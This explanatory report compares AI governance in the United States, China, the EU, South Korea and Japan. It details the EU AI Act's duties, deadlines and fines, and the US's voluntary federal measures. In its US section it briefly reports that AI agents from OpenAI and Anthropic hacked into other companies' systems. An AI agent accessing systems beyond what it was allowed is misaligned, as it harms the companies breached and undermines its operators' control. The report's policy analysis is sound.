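# AI governance capacity in the United States, China, the European Union, South Korea and Japan

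## What is AI governance capacity, and how does it differ from AI capability?

Artificial intelligence (AI) governance capacity is a government's ability to make rules for AI, learn what AI developers are doing, enforce the rules and revise them as the technology changes. AI capability is what a country's developers can build and run, which depends on models, chips, computing power and skilled people. A country can be strong in one and weak in the other. The United States leads the world in building AI models but has no comprehensive federal AI law. The European Union (EU) has such a law, the AI Act, but its companies release very few of the most advanced models. China builds models close behind the American ones and governs them through several separate regulations. South Korea and Japan have each passed a national AI law and have much smaller AI industries.

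The G20 countries had no AI-related laws on record in 2016, according to *Policy and Governance* (2026), a chapter of the yearly AI Index from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, Japan's law took full effect in September 2025 and South Korea's followed in January 2026. Over the same years, AI spread into hiring, medical diagnosis and public administration, and researchers warned that people could misuse the most capable ("frontier") systems for cyber, chemical and biological attacks. In their foreword to the 2026 Index, the co-chairs at Stanford HAI describe a field "scaling faster than the systems around it can adapt", which is one version of the claimed gap between AI capability and governance.

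A law closes such a gap only if the government has the means to apply it and is willing to use them.

### The parts of governance capacity

Governance capacity has seven parts: legal authority, information about developers, technical expertise, money and staff, power to enforce, coordination between agencies, and speed of revision. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) includes most of these in its proposed criteria for comparing governments, and several of the examples below come from its survey of national policies.

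Without legal authority, an agency can only ask for cooperation. South Korea's AI Basic Act requires certain foreign AI providers to appoint a representative in the country, so that officials can deal with someone subject to Korean law. But authority is of little use to a regulator that doesn't know what companies are doing, and companies publish less than they used to. According to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), 80 of the 95 notable models released in 2025 came without their training code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size or training time of several of their largest systems. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of large models to disclose their safety protocols and report incidents.

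Officials then need the technical expertise to judge what they receive. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, had enough in 2026 to evaluate leading Chinese models. Such evaluations take money, staff and often computing power. Japan's ABCI 3.0, a public supercomputer, opened in January 2025 with 6,128 Nvidia H200 chips. Prabhakar and colleagues point out that a government with substantial public computing power can support independent testing directly, while one that depends on imported hardware and foreign cloud companies is more constrained. A public supercomputer alone is weak evidence of governance capacity, since access rules determine who can use it and for what.

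A country can have an AI law without much power to enforce it. Japan's AI Promotion Act allows the government to request information, issue guidance and publicize a company's noncompliance, but not to fine the company. Coordination also becomes harder as more bodies share a task. The EU, for example, splits enforcement of the AI Act between the European Commission, which has an AI Office, and institutions in the member states.

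China is the clearest case of quick revision. Its regulators finalised rules on labelling AI-generated content in March 2025 and brought them into effect that September. The United States moved quickly to deregulate in January 2025, when a new administration revoked its predecessor's main executive order on AI within days of taking office. Both cases show this part of governance capacity, which is the ability to change policy quickly, whether by adding rules or removing them.

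### Binding rules, soft law and the policy portfolio

A binding rule is a duty that the state can enforce, while soft law is guidance or a pledge that carries no penalty. Either can be detailed or vague. The AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency NIST gives organisations practical guidance, but a company may ignore it without penalty. A statute can create a duty and leave nearly all of its working detail to later rules. A regulator in one country and a voluntary guide in another may both address the testing of a model before release, with quite different consequences for a developer who skips it.

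For this reason Prabhakar and colleagues compare whole policy portfolios, meaning all the laws, orders, strategies, guidance and institutional mandates through which a government deals with AI at a given date. An evaluator first fixes a cutoff date and lists every instrument with its legal status, then scores each item from 1 (absent) to 5 (comprehensive), citing the provision that supports the score. The evaluator scores legal force and detail separately. An evaluator who cannot determine from a search whether a provision exists records the item as "not scorable" rather than giving it a 1, because a government that publishes little may still have the rule. The scores describe what governments have put on paper, and Prabhakar and colleagues do not claim that they measure enforcement or results.

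Judging governance capacity by one prominent law would be misleading in nearly all of the five cases. South Korea's AI Basic Act does not cover rights over personal data and automated decisions, which come from the country's Personal Information Protection Act. China has no general AI law, and sets out providers' duties in separate measures on synthetic media, generative AI, labelling and cybersecurity. Counting laws is also misleading. Stanford HAI counted 25 AI-related laws passed in the United States from 2016 to 2025, 17 in South Korea, 10 in Japan and one in China, even though China regulates chatbots. Stanford HAI warns that the number of laws does not measure their significance, since one major law can outweigh dozens of narrow ones.

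What the portfolio includes matters most for the United States. The framework leaves out subnational law unless the evaluator declares otherwise, but American state legislatures passed 150 AI-related bills in 2025. A purely federal portfolio would omit California's laws, although The Next Web (2026) reported that the state received $218 billion of private AI investment that year, over three quarters of the national total.

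Some binding rules apply only to models trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations, called a training-compute threshold. Typical thresholds are 10^25 and 10^26 operations, and South Korea uses 10^26 as part of its definition of high-performance AI. Such thresholds appeal to lawmakers because outsiders can check, at least roughly, whether a model exceeds them. Even when a developer discloses no total, the research group Epoch AI estimates training compute from the hardware used and how long it ran, or from the model's design and the amount of training data.

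A compute threshold measures an input, however, and a model can be highly capable without crossing it. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 10^10 chip-seconds, for the main training of its V3 model. Chips run well below their theoretical peak in practice, but even at that peak, roughly 2 × 10^15 operations a second, the training would have used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the South Korean threshold. Yet R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3, briefly matched the top American model in February 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026).

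### Measuring a society's capacity to withstand harm

Rules aimed at developers are one defence against AI risk. The harm a misused model does also depends on where it lands, and a country cannot regulate every developer whose model reaches its people. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, therefore set out to measure the society that faces the risk. They divide its condition into three:

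- Vulnerability covers background conditions that make a society more susceptible to harm. For cyber attacks, an indicator might be how heavily the country relies on digital services.
- Coping capacity covers the resources for absorbing a shock and recovering in its immediate aftermath, such as the number of cybersecurity professionals or, for a biological attack, stockpiles of medical countermeasures.
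- Adaptive capacity covers policies and other measures that lower the risk over the medium and long term. Screening of orders for synthetic DNA is one, and a steady supply of newly trained security specialists is another.

A count of laws would measure only part of the last item. Suppose two countries pass the same law on reporting cyber incidents, but hospitals install software patches within days in one and within months in the other. The second country is in more danger, even though the count is the same for both. The framework's indicator for patch adoption, under coping capacity, would reflect this difference. The framework is also broader than governance capacity as defined above, because it includes public health and economic development. But its sample indicators concern a society's defences more than a regulator's power over developers, so it cannot replace an examination of the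 regulator.

The framework is still a prototype. Gandhi and colleagues concede that vulnerability and coping capacity overlap. They considered separating the two by defining vulnerability as the harm that would follow if society made no meaningful response, but decided this was too hard to put into practice. When they tried the framework on Australia, they did not attempt an overall score because they had no agreed standard of adequate resilience, and many of their data sources were rankings, which show how a country compares with others but give little indication of whether it is safe. The exercise did identify specific weaknesses, including in health stockpiles and the screening of purchases of chemical and biological materials, and such findings are probably more useful to a government than a score.

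### Where AI capability lies in late 2026

The strongest models come from the United States. Independent assessments cited by Prabhakar and colleagues put the leading Chinese systems about three to eight months behind the best closed American ones by mid-2026. On Arena, a public site where users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, the top American model scored 1,503 in March 2026 and the top Chinese model 1,464, a lead of 2.7%, according to 方 (2026) in *美國 AI 投資逾 2859 億美元遙遙領先 中國模型表現差距卻不到 3%*, a Taiwanese news report on the AI Index. This widely quoted percentage means little because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. On the usual formula for these ratings, a 39-point lead implies that users would prefer the American model in about 56 of every 100 direct comparisons. The estimate in months is more useful for governance because it suggests that a dangerous ability that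 first appears in an American model may well appear in a Chinese one within the year.

The table gives three measures for the five economies. The model counts come from Stanford HAI. The investment figures come from 方, except Europe's, which comes from Europa Press' *Europa capta el 6% de la inversión privada mundial en IA* (2026). The chip shares come from EPIC and IDEAS Research Institute's *AI Competitiveness Tracker* (2026), last revised on 26 November 2026.

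| Economy | Notable AI models, 2025 | Private AI investment, latest figures | Share of world AI chip compute, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50 | $285.9 billion | 72% |
| China | 30 | $12.4 billion | 9.9% |
| European Union | 1 (France) | about 6% of world total (Europe) | 5.1% |
| South Korea | 5 | within the $46 billion outside the US and China | 0.4% |
| Japan | none listed | within the $46 billion outside the US and China | 1.6% |

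Epoch AI selects "notable" models by hand, based on technical advances, historical importance or citations. Stanford HAI's web summary, *Research and Development*, gives different counts, 59 for the United States and 35 for China, but the ratio is nearly the same. The investment column understates China's total because it leaves out state money. 方 cites an estimate that government guidance funds put $184 billion into Chinese AI companies between 2000 and 2023. China's chip total is also uncertain because of smuggling. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of Epoch AI's research, gives a median estimate that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's computing power, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

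South Korea is stronger than its row suggests, since Samsung and SK Hynix make memory chips that AI systems everywhere use. The EU uses AI heavily but builds little of it. Its businesses adopt AI at the same rate as American ones, according to figures from EPIC and IDEAS Research Institute, but it has about a nineteenth as many AI chips per person as the United States. European regulators therefore deal mostly with models that foreign companies built.

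### How capability bears on the power to govern

Capability can help a government to govern because it brings skilled people whom an agency might hire and puts developers within reach of the courts. But *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) distinguishes between countries where AI companies have their headquarters and countries where production takes place, and finds that neither alone gives the government control. Ownership also complicates the chip shares, since a data centre in Europe or Japan may well belong to an American firm. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

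Some assessments treat governance as part of capability. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, counts governance as one of four pillars of national competitiveness, alongside science and technology, human capital and the economy. Its list of possible indicators includes both "binding AI regulation or soft law" and the burden of government regulation. This approach suits an analyst who wants to know which country will sell more AI, but it is a poor guide to which government could stop a dangerous product, because a rule that slows an industry may count against competitiveness and still be good governance. Prabhakar and colleagues, by contrast, keep computing power and economic size out of their policy scores and report them as context.

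Unlike the other four, the EU is a union of 27 states. It belongs in the comparison because the AI Act binds all of them, so a company selling an AI system faces the same core duties in France as in Poland. Looking only at France or Germany would miss the main source of those duties. But much of the enforcement falls to national institutions with their own budgets and staff, so the Act can be well enforced in one member state and hardly at all in another, a difference that treating the EU as a single state would hide.

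## What does the EU's AI Act require, and when?

The AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) sorts AI systems by the harm they could do. It bans a few practices, sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, requires disclosure of chatbots and synthetic media, and leaves most other systems alone. The European Commission's 2021 proposal contained only these categories. The European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments sit, later added a chapter on general-purpose AI models (mainly large language models), which can perform many tasks and be built into many products.

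Most duties fall on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name. A deployer uses a system for professional purposes. Under the amended text, which the law firm Osborne Clarke sets out in full in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act applies to a provider in California or Hangzhou if it sells into the Union or if people in the Union use its system's output. The Act does not cover systems solely for military, defence or national security purposes, or research and testing before release.

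### Banned practices

Article 5 binds providers and deployers alike, and its first eight bans have applied since 2 February 2025. They cover:

- manipulating people in ways that cause significant harm
- exploiting weaknesses due to age, disability or poverty
- social scoring
- predicting crimes from personality traits alone
- building facial recognition databases by indiscriminate scraping
- inferring emotions at work or school, except for medical or safety reasons
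- sorting people by race, politics or sexual orientation from biometric data
- live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions such as searches for missing people

Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices* that each case needs its own assessment. The Commission's guidelines on the bans are not binding, but they show how the Commission interprets the bans.

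The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act to add two more bans, which took effect on 2 December 2026. One covers AI that produces realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's consent, and the other covers child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the law if it designs a system to produce such material, or if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get it from a system that lacks reasonable safeguards, such as filters or training the model to refuse. A general image generator with good safeguards therefore remains legal even if someone occasionally defeats them, though a user who does so on purpose breaks the law.

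### High-risk systems, and the case of a hiring tool

An AI system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. First, it can be a product, such as a medical device or a lift, or a safety component of one, if the product needs an outside safety assessment under the laws listed in Annex I. Second, it can be used in a sensitive field listed in Annex III, such as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, credit, policing, migration or justice.

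Suppose a company sells software that filters job applications by comparing CVs with a job description and giving recruiters a list of the "top 5 candidates". The European Commission's *Employment*, a page of worked examples, classes such a tool as high-risk even though recruiters may override the ranking, because the scores are a primary input to their decision. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, a law firm's note on the Commission's draft guidelines, warns employers that putting a human in the loop does not by itself change the classification.

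Less influential tools, such as software that schedules interviews or organises CVs in a searchable database, qualify for an exemption because they perform a narrow task. A tool that helps applicants improve their own CVs is outside the category because the employer does not control it. But a tool that profiles individuals, such as one that gives each applicant a risk score from a background check, never qualifies for the exemption. A provider that claims the exemption must document its reasoning before release and register the system in an EU database, so the regulator can see who has claimed it.

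The provider of the ranking tool must do most of its work before the first sale. It must identify and reduce the tool's risks, and keep doing so for as long as the tool is in use. It must also check its training data for errors, gaps and bias. If the data came from ten years of hiring in which managers mostly chose men, the tool could learn to prefer men, and the provider would have to detect and correct this. Checking for bias may require sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnicity, which European privacy law normally protects. Regulation 2026/1744 lets providers use such data when synthetic or anonymised data is not enough, provided that they restrict access to it and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

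The provider must also write technical documentation, build in automatic logs, give employers clear instructions, and design the tool so that a person can oversee it. The tool must be suitably accurate and secure. The provider then assesses whether the tool meets these requirements, signs a declaration that it does, attaches the CE mark used on European products and registers the tool. No outside body has to examine a hiring tool first, though the regulator can demand the paperwork later. Among the Annex III uses, only biometric systems currently involve outside assessors.

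The employer is the deployer, and the European Commission's *Article 26* lists its duties. It must follow the instructions for using the tool, assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to do it, and make sure any input data it controls are relevant and representative. It must keep the logs for at least six months and stop using the tool if it has reason to think it presents a risk under the Act. Before using the tool at the workplace, the employer must inform workers' representatives and the workers affected. It must also tell job applicants that a high-risk system is helping to decide their case.

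These high-risk duties do not apply yet. They begin for hiring tools on 2 December 2027, with a large exemption for older systems. A tool already on the market before that date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. If a public authority uses the tool, however, the provider and the authority must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. New copies of an existing version count as already on the market, so a vendor could release a tool in November 2027 and sell it unchanged for years. Few vendors could rely on this for long because hiring software changes often, but the exemption gives them a reason not to change old designs.

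### Transparency duties

Article 50 applies to many systems that are not high-risk. Providers of chatbots must make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output so that software can detect that it is AI-generated. Deployers must disclose deepfakes, and must tell people when a system is reading their emotions or sorting them by biometric traits. They must also label AI-written text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

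These duties began on 2 August 2026, but the marking duty applies from 2 December for providers with generative systems already on the market. According to the law firm Cobalt, the Commission has published guidelines on Article 50, and companies can also use a voluntary code on marking. A hiring tool that interviews applicants through a chatbot must therefore already identify itself as AI, but the high-risk rules will not apply to its ranking of those applicants for another year.

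The Act originally required providers and deployers to ensure a sufficient level of "AI literacy" among people who operate AI for them. Since July 2026 they need only take measures to support it, and the law explicitly does not require them to guarantee any particular level.

### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

Every provider of a general-purpose model has had four main duties since 2 August 2025. It must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give companies that build on the model the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the model's training content. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

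Systemic risk is the risk that the most capable models cause large-scale harm, for example to public health or security, which can spread through the many products built on them. The Act presumes that a model is capable enough to pose this risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this threshold, or of learning that it will, but may argue that its model is an exception.

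The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as its test results, number of users and access to tools. This power matters for efficient developers such as DeepSeek. The main training of its V3 model would have reached 10^25 operations only if the chips had averaged half their theoretical peak, which is higher than large training runs usually achieve. V3 may therefore have fallen below even the EU's threshold, which is a tenth of South Korea's.

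Providers of models with systemic risk have further duties, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* reproduces:

- They must evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it behave dangerously.
- They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at the level of the Union.
- They must protect both the model and its physical infrastructure against attack, since someone who steals a model can remove its safeguards.
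- They must track and report serious incidents.

The Act does not specify how much testing is enough or what level of risk is acceptable. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, supplies much of the detail in chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Under the safety and security chapter, each signatory sets out in advance which risks it will accept, within the Code's terms, so two companies can accept different levels of risk. Each company then assesses its models for four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation. It reports the results to the Commission's AI Office.

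Signing the Code is voluntary. The law firm Arendt records that on 1 August 2025 the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, confirmed that the Code was an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Under *Article 55*, a company that follows neither the Code nor a European standard must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. Signatories therefore have a known method of compliance and do not have to devise and defend their own.

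The Commission's list of signatories in August 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code went beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the list. Companies that place models on the EU market owe the same duties under the Act whether or not they signed.

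A company gains a legal presumption of compliance by following a harmonised standard, a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, but not by signing the Code. The Commission could once formally approve the Code and give it general validity across the Union, but Regulation 2026/1744 removed that power on the ground that codes have only "limited legal effect". The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its researchers updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models by then.

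### The timetable and why it changed

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and was to apply in stages, the last starting on 2 August 2027. Regulation 2026/1744 moved the final date to 2 August 2028. The new dates below appear in the regulation and in the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| Rules | Date as first adopted | Date after Regulation 2026/1744 |
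|---|---|---|
| First eight bans | 2 February 2025 | unchanged |
| Bans on non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material | none | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | unchanged |
| Fines for providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | unchanged |
| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026 | unchanged, except marking by existing generative systems: 2 December 2026 |
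| High-risk uses in Annex III, including hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| At least one regulatory sandbox per member state | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |

(A regulatory sandbox is a scheme in which companies develop and test new systems under an authority's supervision.)

Parliament and the Council signed the amending regulation on 8 July 2026, and it took effect on 27 July, six days before the hiring rules were due to apply. Companies that had prepared on time had already borne most of the cost by then, so the sixteen-month delay mainly benefited those that had waited.

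Parliament and the Council gave two main reasons: the technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities and assessment systems. The standards matter because the Act's requirements are broad. For example, it requires a hiring tool to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no figure. A harmonised standard would specify tests and procedures for meeting such a requirement. Once the EU has published a reference to the standard in its Official Journal, a company that follows the standard is presumed to meet the corresponding requirement, and an authority that disagrees has to show why.

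According to the European Parliament's timeline, the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to produce standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the rest were still in development.

Missing standards can also mean that makers of regulated products need an outside assessment. Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it has followed harmonised standards. When the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer keeps this option only if harmonised standards, or official substitutes called common specifications, also cover all the Act's technical requirements for the AI. One standard on quality management is far from enough to meet that condition.

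Regulation 2026/1744 also made lasting changes. It took machinery out of the Act's direct high-risk regime, and the Commission must write matching requirements into machinery law by August 2028. It narrowed the definition of a safety component, so that a feature for convenience or efficiency counts only if its failure would endanger people's health or safety.

Critics have objected to the delay for opposite reasons. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real", arguing that the Act overregulates and imposes too much on high-risk systems, and that the EU postponed the requirements without fixing this. The criticism is fair for hiring tools, because their providers will face nearly the same duties in December 2027 as they would have faced in August 2026.

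The other objection is that the delay leaves the people these systems judge with less protection. If a biased tool rejects an applicant in early 2027, the Act's rules on training data and human oversight will not yet apply, and the applicant must rely on older discrimination and data protection law. Lawmakers insisted that they were not lowering the level of protection, which is largely true of the rules that will eventually apply, but not of the sixteen months before then or of tools that will escape the duties because they reached the market in that time.

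Both objections would be weaker if the standards had been ready. Enforcing the rules on the original date would have held companies to requirements whose details were unsettled, and some countries did not yet have authorities to enforce them. The new dates apply whether or not the standards are finished. If the standards are late again, the EU will have to choose in 2027 between enforcing the rules without them and granting another delay.

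### Who enforces the Act, and how large the fines are

The Commission alone supervises general-purpose models, through the AI Office. The Act defines the Office as a function of the Commission, not an independent agency, so the institution that proposes EU laws and promotes European industry also decides whether to fine a model's provider.

National market surveillance authorities supervise most AI systems, but Regulation 2026/1744 expanded the exceptions. The AI Office is now solely responsible for supervising systems whose developer, or another company in the same group, also built the underlying general-purpose model. It is also solely responsible for AI within the very large online platforms and search engines that the EU has designated under its Digital Services Act. National authorities remain responsible for certain sensitive cases, including critical infrastructure, policing, border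 control, justice and AI in regulated products.

If a start-up in Lyon builds the hiring tool on an OpenAI model, the French authority supervises the start-up and the Commission supervises OpenAI's model. If OpenAI sells its own hiring tool, the Commission's AI Office supervises both the tool and the model. In either case, a French employer that uses the tool answers to the French authority. The AI Office would probably also supervise a candidate-ranking feature inside LinkedIn, because LinkedIn is a designated platform.

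A national authority that suspects a breach in an area the AI Office supervises can ask the Office to act, and the Office must answer within four months. The Office can demand information, enter business premises, copy records and seal rooms, although it needs a judge's permission where national law requires it. It can also accept a company's promises to change and make them binding. The regulation calls for adequate resources, including enough permanent expert staff, but doesn't specify how many.

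Article 99 sets three levels of maximum fine for breaches involving AI systems. For a large company, the ceiling is the higher of the two amounts:

| Breach | Fixed amount | Share of worldwide annual turnover |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | €35 million | 7% |
| Most other duties, including high-risk and transparency duties | €15 million | 3% |
| Incorrect or misleading information to authorities | €7.5 million | 1% |

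Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3% of turnover under Article 101. At the two upper levels of fines, the percentage exceeds the fixed sum once turnover passes €500 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts, so a firm with a turnover of €10 million could be fined at most €300,000 for breaking the high-risk rules. Regulation 2026/1744 extended this lower maximum to somewhat larger firms, called small mid-caps, except for banned practices.

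The AI Office can also impose daily penalties on companies whose systems it supervises, to make them submit to an inspection or obey a decision. The limit is 5% of average daily turnover. A company with yearly sales of €36.5 billion, or €100 million a day, would pay up to €5 million for each day of refusal. Daily penalties may work better than a single fine against a company that would gain from delay, though the company can challenge either in the EU's Court of Justice.

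### What does the Act cost European firms?

*EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports a European Commission estimate that compliance adds €23,850 to €40,400 to the cost of each system for certain high-risk AI systems. That is 1.2% to 2% of annual turnover for a start-up with one product and €2 million in sales, but negligible for a company with sales of €1 billion. The Act is therefore most burdensome for the small firms that European governments most want to see grow.

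Critics can also cite the EU's own lawmakers, who wrote in Regulation 2026/1744 that the late standards and national arrangements had made the burden "heavier than expected". Banks, which use AI to judge borrowers, welcomed the postponement (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*). Their relief suggests they expected considerable work, but it does not show how much that work would cost, and firms in any industry tend to welcome a later deadline.

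Defenders of the Act can point out that most AI systems carry few or no duties under it, and that the cost per system is small compared with the harm that a biased hiring or credit tool could do to thousands of people. The law also makes concessions to small firms, including simpler documentation and quality management, and priority access to sandboxes. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a press release on the June 2026 vote, presented the amendments as helping companies while keeping the law's main provisions intact.

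The Act's duties on general-purpose models fall mainly on American and Chinese companies and may help European businesses. Thousands of European firms build products on those companies' models, and the Act entitles these firms to documentation they might otherwise struggle to get.

Broader economic figures reveal little about the Act's economic effects. Europe attracts only about 6% of the world's private AI investment, which critics could blame on regulation, but defenders could reply that European businesses adopt AI at the same rate as American ones. The high-risk duties, the most expensive part of the Act for ordinary firms, do not apply yet, so the cost of complying with them cannot explain either figure, though fear of future rules may have discouraged some investors. Better evidence will come only after companies have worked under the rules for a year or two, which now means 2029 at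 the earliest.

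## How does the United States govern AI without a general federal law?

No federal statute requires American AI companies to test their most capable models, publish safety plans or tell the government what they are building. Federal policy consists of presidential orders, voluntary agreements, older, general laws that also cover AI, rules for government purchases, and controls on chip exports. The binding rules written for frontier developers come from the states.

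### Federal policy since 2023

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, came closest to a binding federal rule. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry. Any company training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the Commerce Department about its training plans, protection against theft and safety test results. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower. In September 2024 the department proposed a regulation that would have made the reports quarterly, but it never finalized the rule.

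Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which made American dominance in AI the goal of federal policy, told officials to undo conflicting measures taken under Biden's order, and called for an action plan. Congress had no part in either step. Trump could remove the reporting duty by executive order because Biden had created it that way.

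The AI Action Plan followed in July 2025 and contained, by CIO Dive's count, more than 90 federal policy actions. Most promote the industry, for example by speeding up permits for data centres. The plan also called for CAISI, the federal testing centre, to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a legislative framework that recommended overriding state laws on AI development and leaving oversight to existing regulators instead of creating a new one.

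The administration's attitude to frontier risk changed after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at cyber attacks, in April 2026. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, writes that officials had spent months dismissing AI's national security risks before this "remarkable shift". In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI evaluate their models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar agreements in 2024.

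On 2 June, Trump signed an order that encourages developers to give the government early access to "covered frontier models", which it defines by their cyber abilities, not by training compute. The order allows 30 days of access, down from 90 in an earlier draft, and Trump had postponed the signing after industry complained of overregulation, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The order also forbids officials to treat the arrangement as a licensing requirement, The Washington Times (2026) reported. Developers can therefore decline to give early access, or release their models on schedule even if government testers find something alarming.

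Pressure grew over the summer, when OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems. On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the companies promised to let independent auditors assess whether their AI systems work as intended, and to work to prevent those systems from accessing others in unintended ways. Trump compared the document to a constitution and said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety. He also ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which changes nothing for developers.

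The table lists the main federal actions on frontier AI up to early December 2026.

| Date | Action | Effect on frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Executive Order 14110 | Binding reports above 10^26 operations, until January 2025 |
| August 2024 | Testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | Voluntary |
| January 2025 | Executive Order 14179 | No duties; began the removal of Biden-era measures |
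| July 2025 | AI Action Plan | No duties; asked CAISI to evaluate models |
| December 2025 | Order against state AI laws | No duties; aimed at the states |
| March 2026 | Legislative framework | Recommendations to Congress |
| May 2026 | Testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI | Voluntary |
| June 2026 | Order on AI innovation and security | Voluntary access for up to 30 days before release |
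| September 2026 | Accord with six companies | Voluntary audits and internal controls |

The companies accept more government testing in 2026 than they did in 2024, but the government has less power to require it than it had in 2023. Voluntary access works well while a developer and an administration agree, but the government has little recourse if a company in close competition decides that a month is too long to wait.

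### Existing laws, NIST's framework and procurement

Two weeks before the accord, Trump had dismissed calls for new AI laws and written that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies", as quoted in Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). His claim is partly true. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, whether or not they involve AI. The Food and Drug Administration reviews medical devices that contain AI, and road safety regulators can order the recall of a defective self-driving car. State attorneys general have consumer protection powers similar to the FTC's and are using them against AI companies.

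The FTC's power also makes voluntary promises partly enforceable. If a company tells customers that independent auditors check its models, and no auditor does, the FTC could treat the statement as deception. But the FTC cannot hold a company to a promise the company never made, so companies have an incentive to keep their statements vague.

These laws mostly apply only after harm has occurred. From December 2027, a tool that ranks job applicants will have to meet detailed European requirements before its first sale, but an American vendor can sell the same tool in the United States without any federal assessment or registration. If the tool rejects women at a much higher rate than men, the Civil Rights Act may make the employer liable unless the ranking is properly related to the job. However, Trump told federal agencies in April 2025 to give such cases low priority when nobody intended to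 discriminate. A rejected applicant can still sue, but must first find out that software made the ranking, and no general federal rule requires the employer to disclose this.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) gives companies a voluntary method for managing AI risks, with four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. An employer using an AI hiring tool, for example, would assign responsibility for the tool, identify whom it affects, measure its error rates for different groups, and then fix or withdraw it. Lawmakers can give the framework legal consequences. Texas, for example, gives companies that follow it a defence against claims under the state's AI law.

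The federal government has more direct control over what it buys. Instructions issued by the White House budget office in April 2025 require agencies to test AI systems and assess their effects before relying on them for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety. HSToday's *Trump Signs Trio of AI-Focused Executive Orders* describes the three orders that Trump signed alongside the Action Plan, one of which concerned ideological bias in the government's AI tools. Agencies now write terms on political neutrality into contracts for language models. Procurement rules can affect what a vendor sells to other customers, because the vendor may not want to maintain a separate version for the government. But they don't bind developers that don't want federal contracts. The government can also use its buying power to demand fewer limits on a model, as in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

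### What do chip export controls govern?

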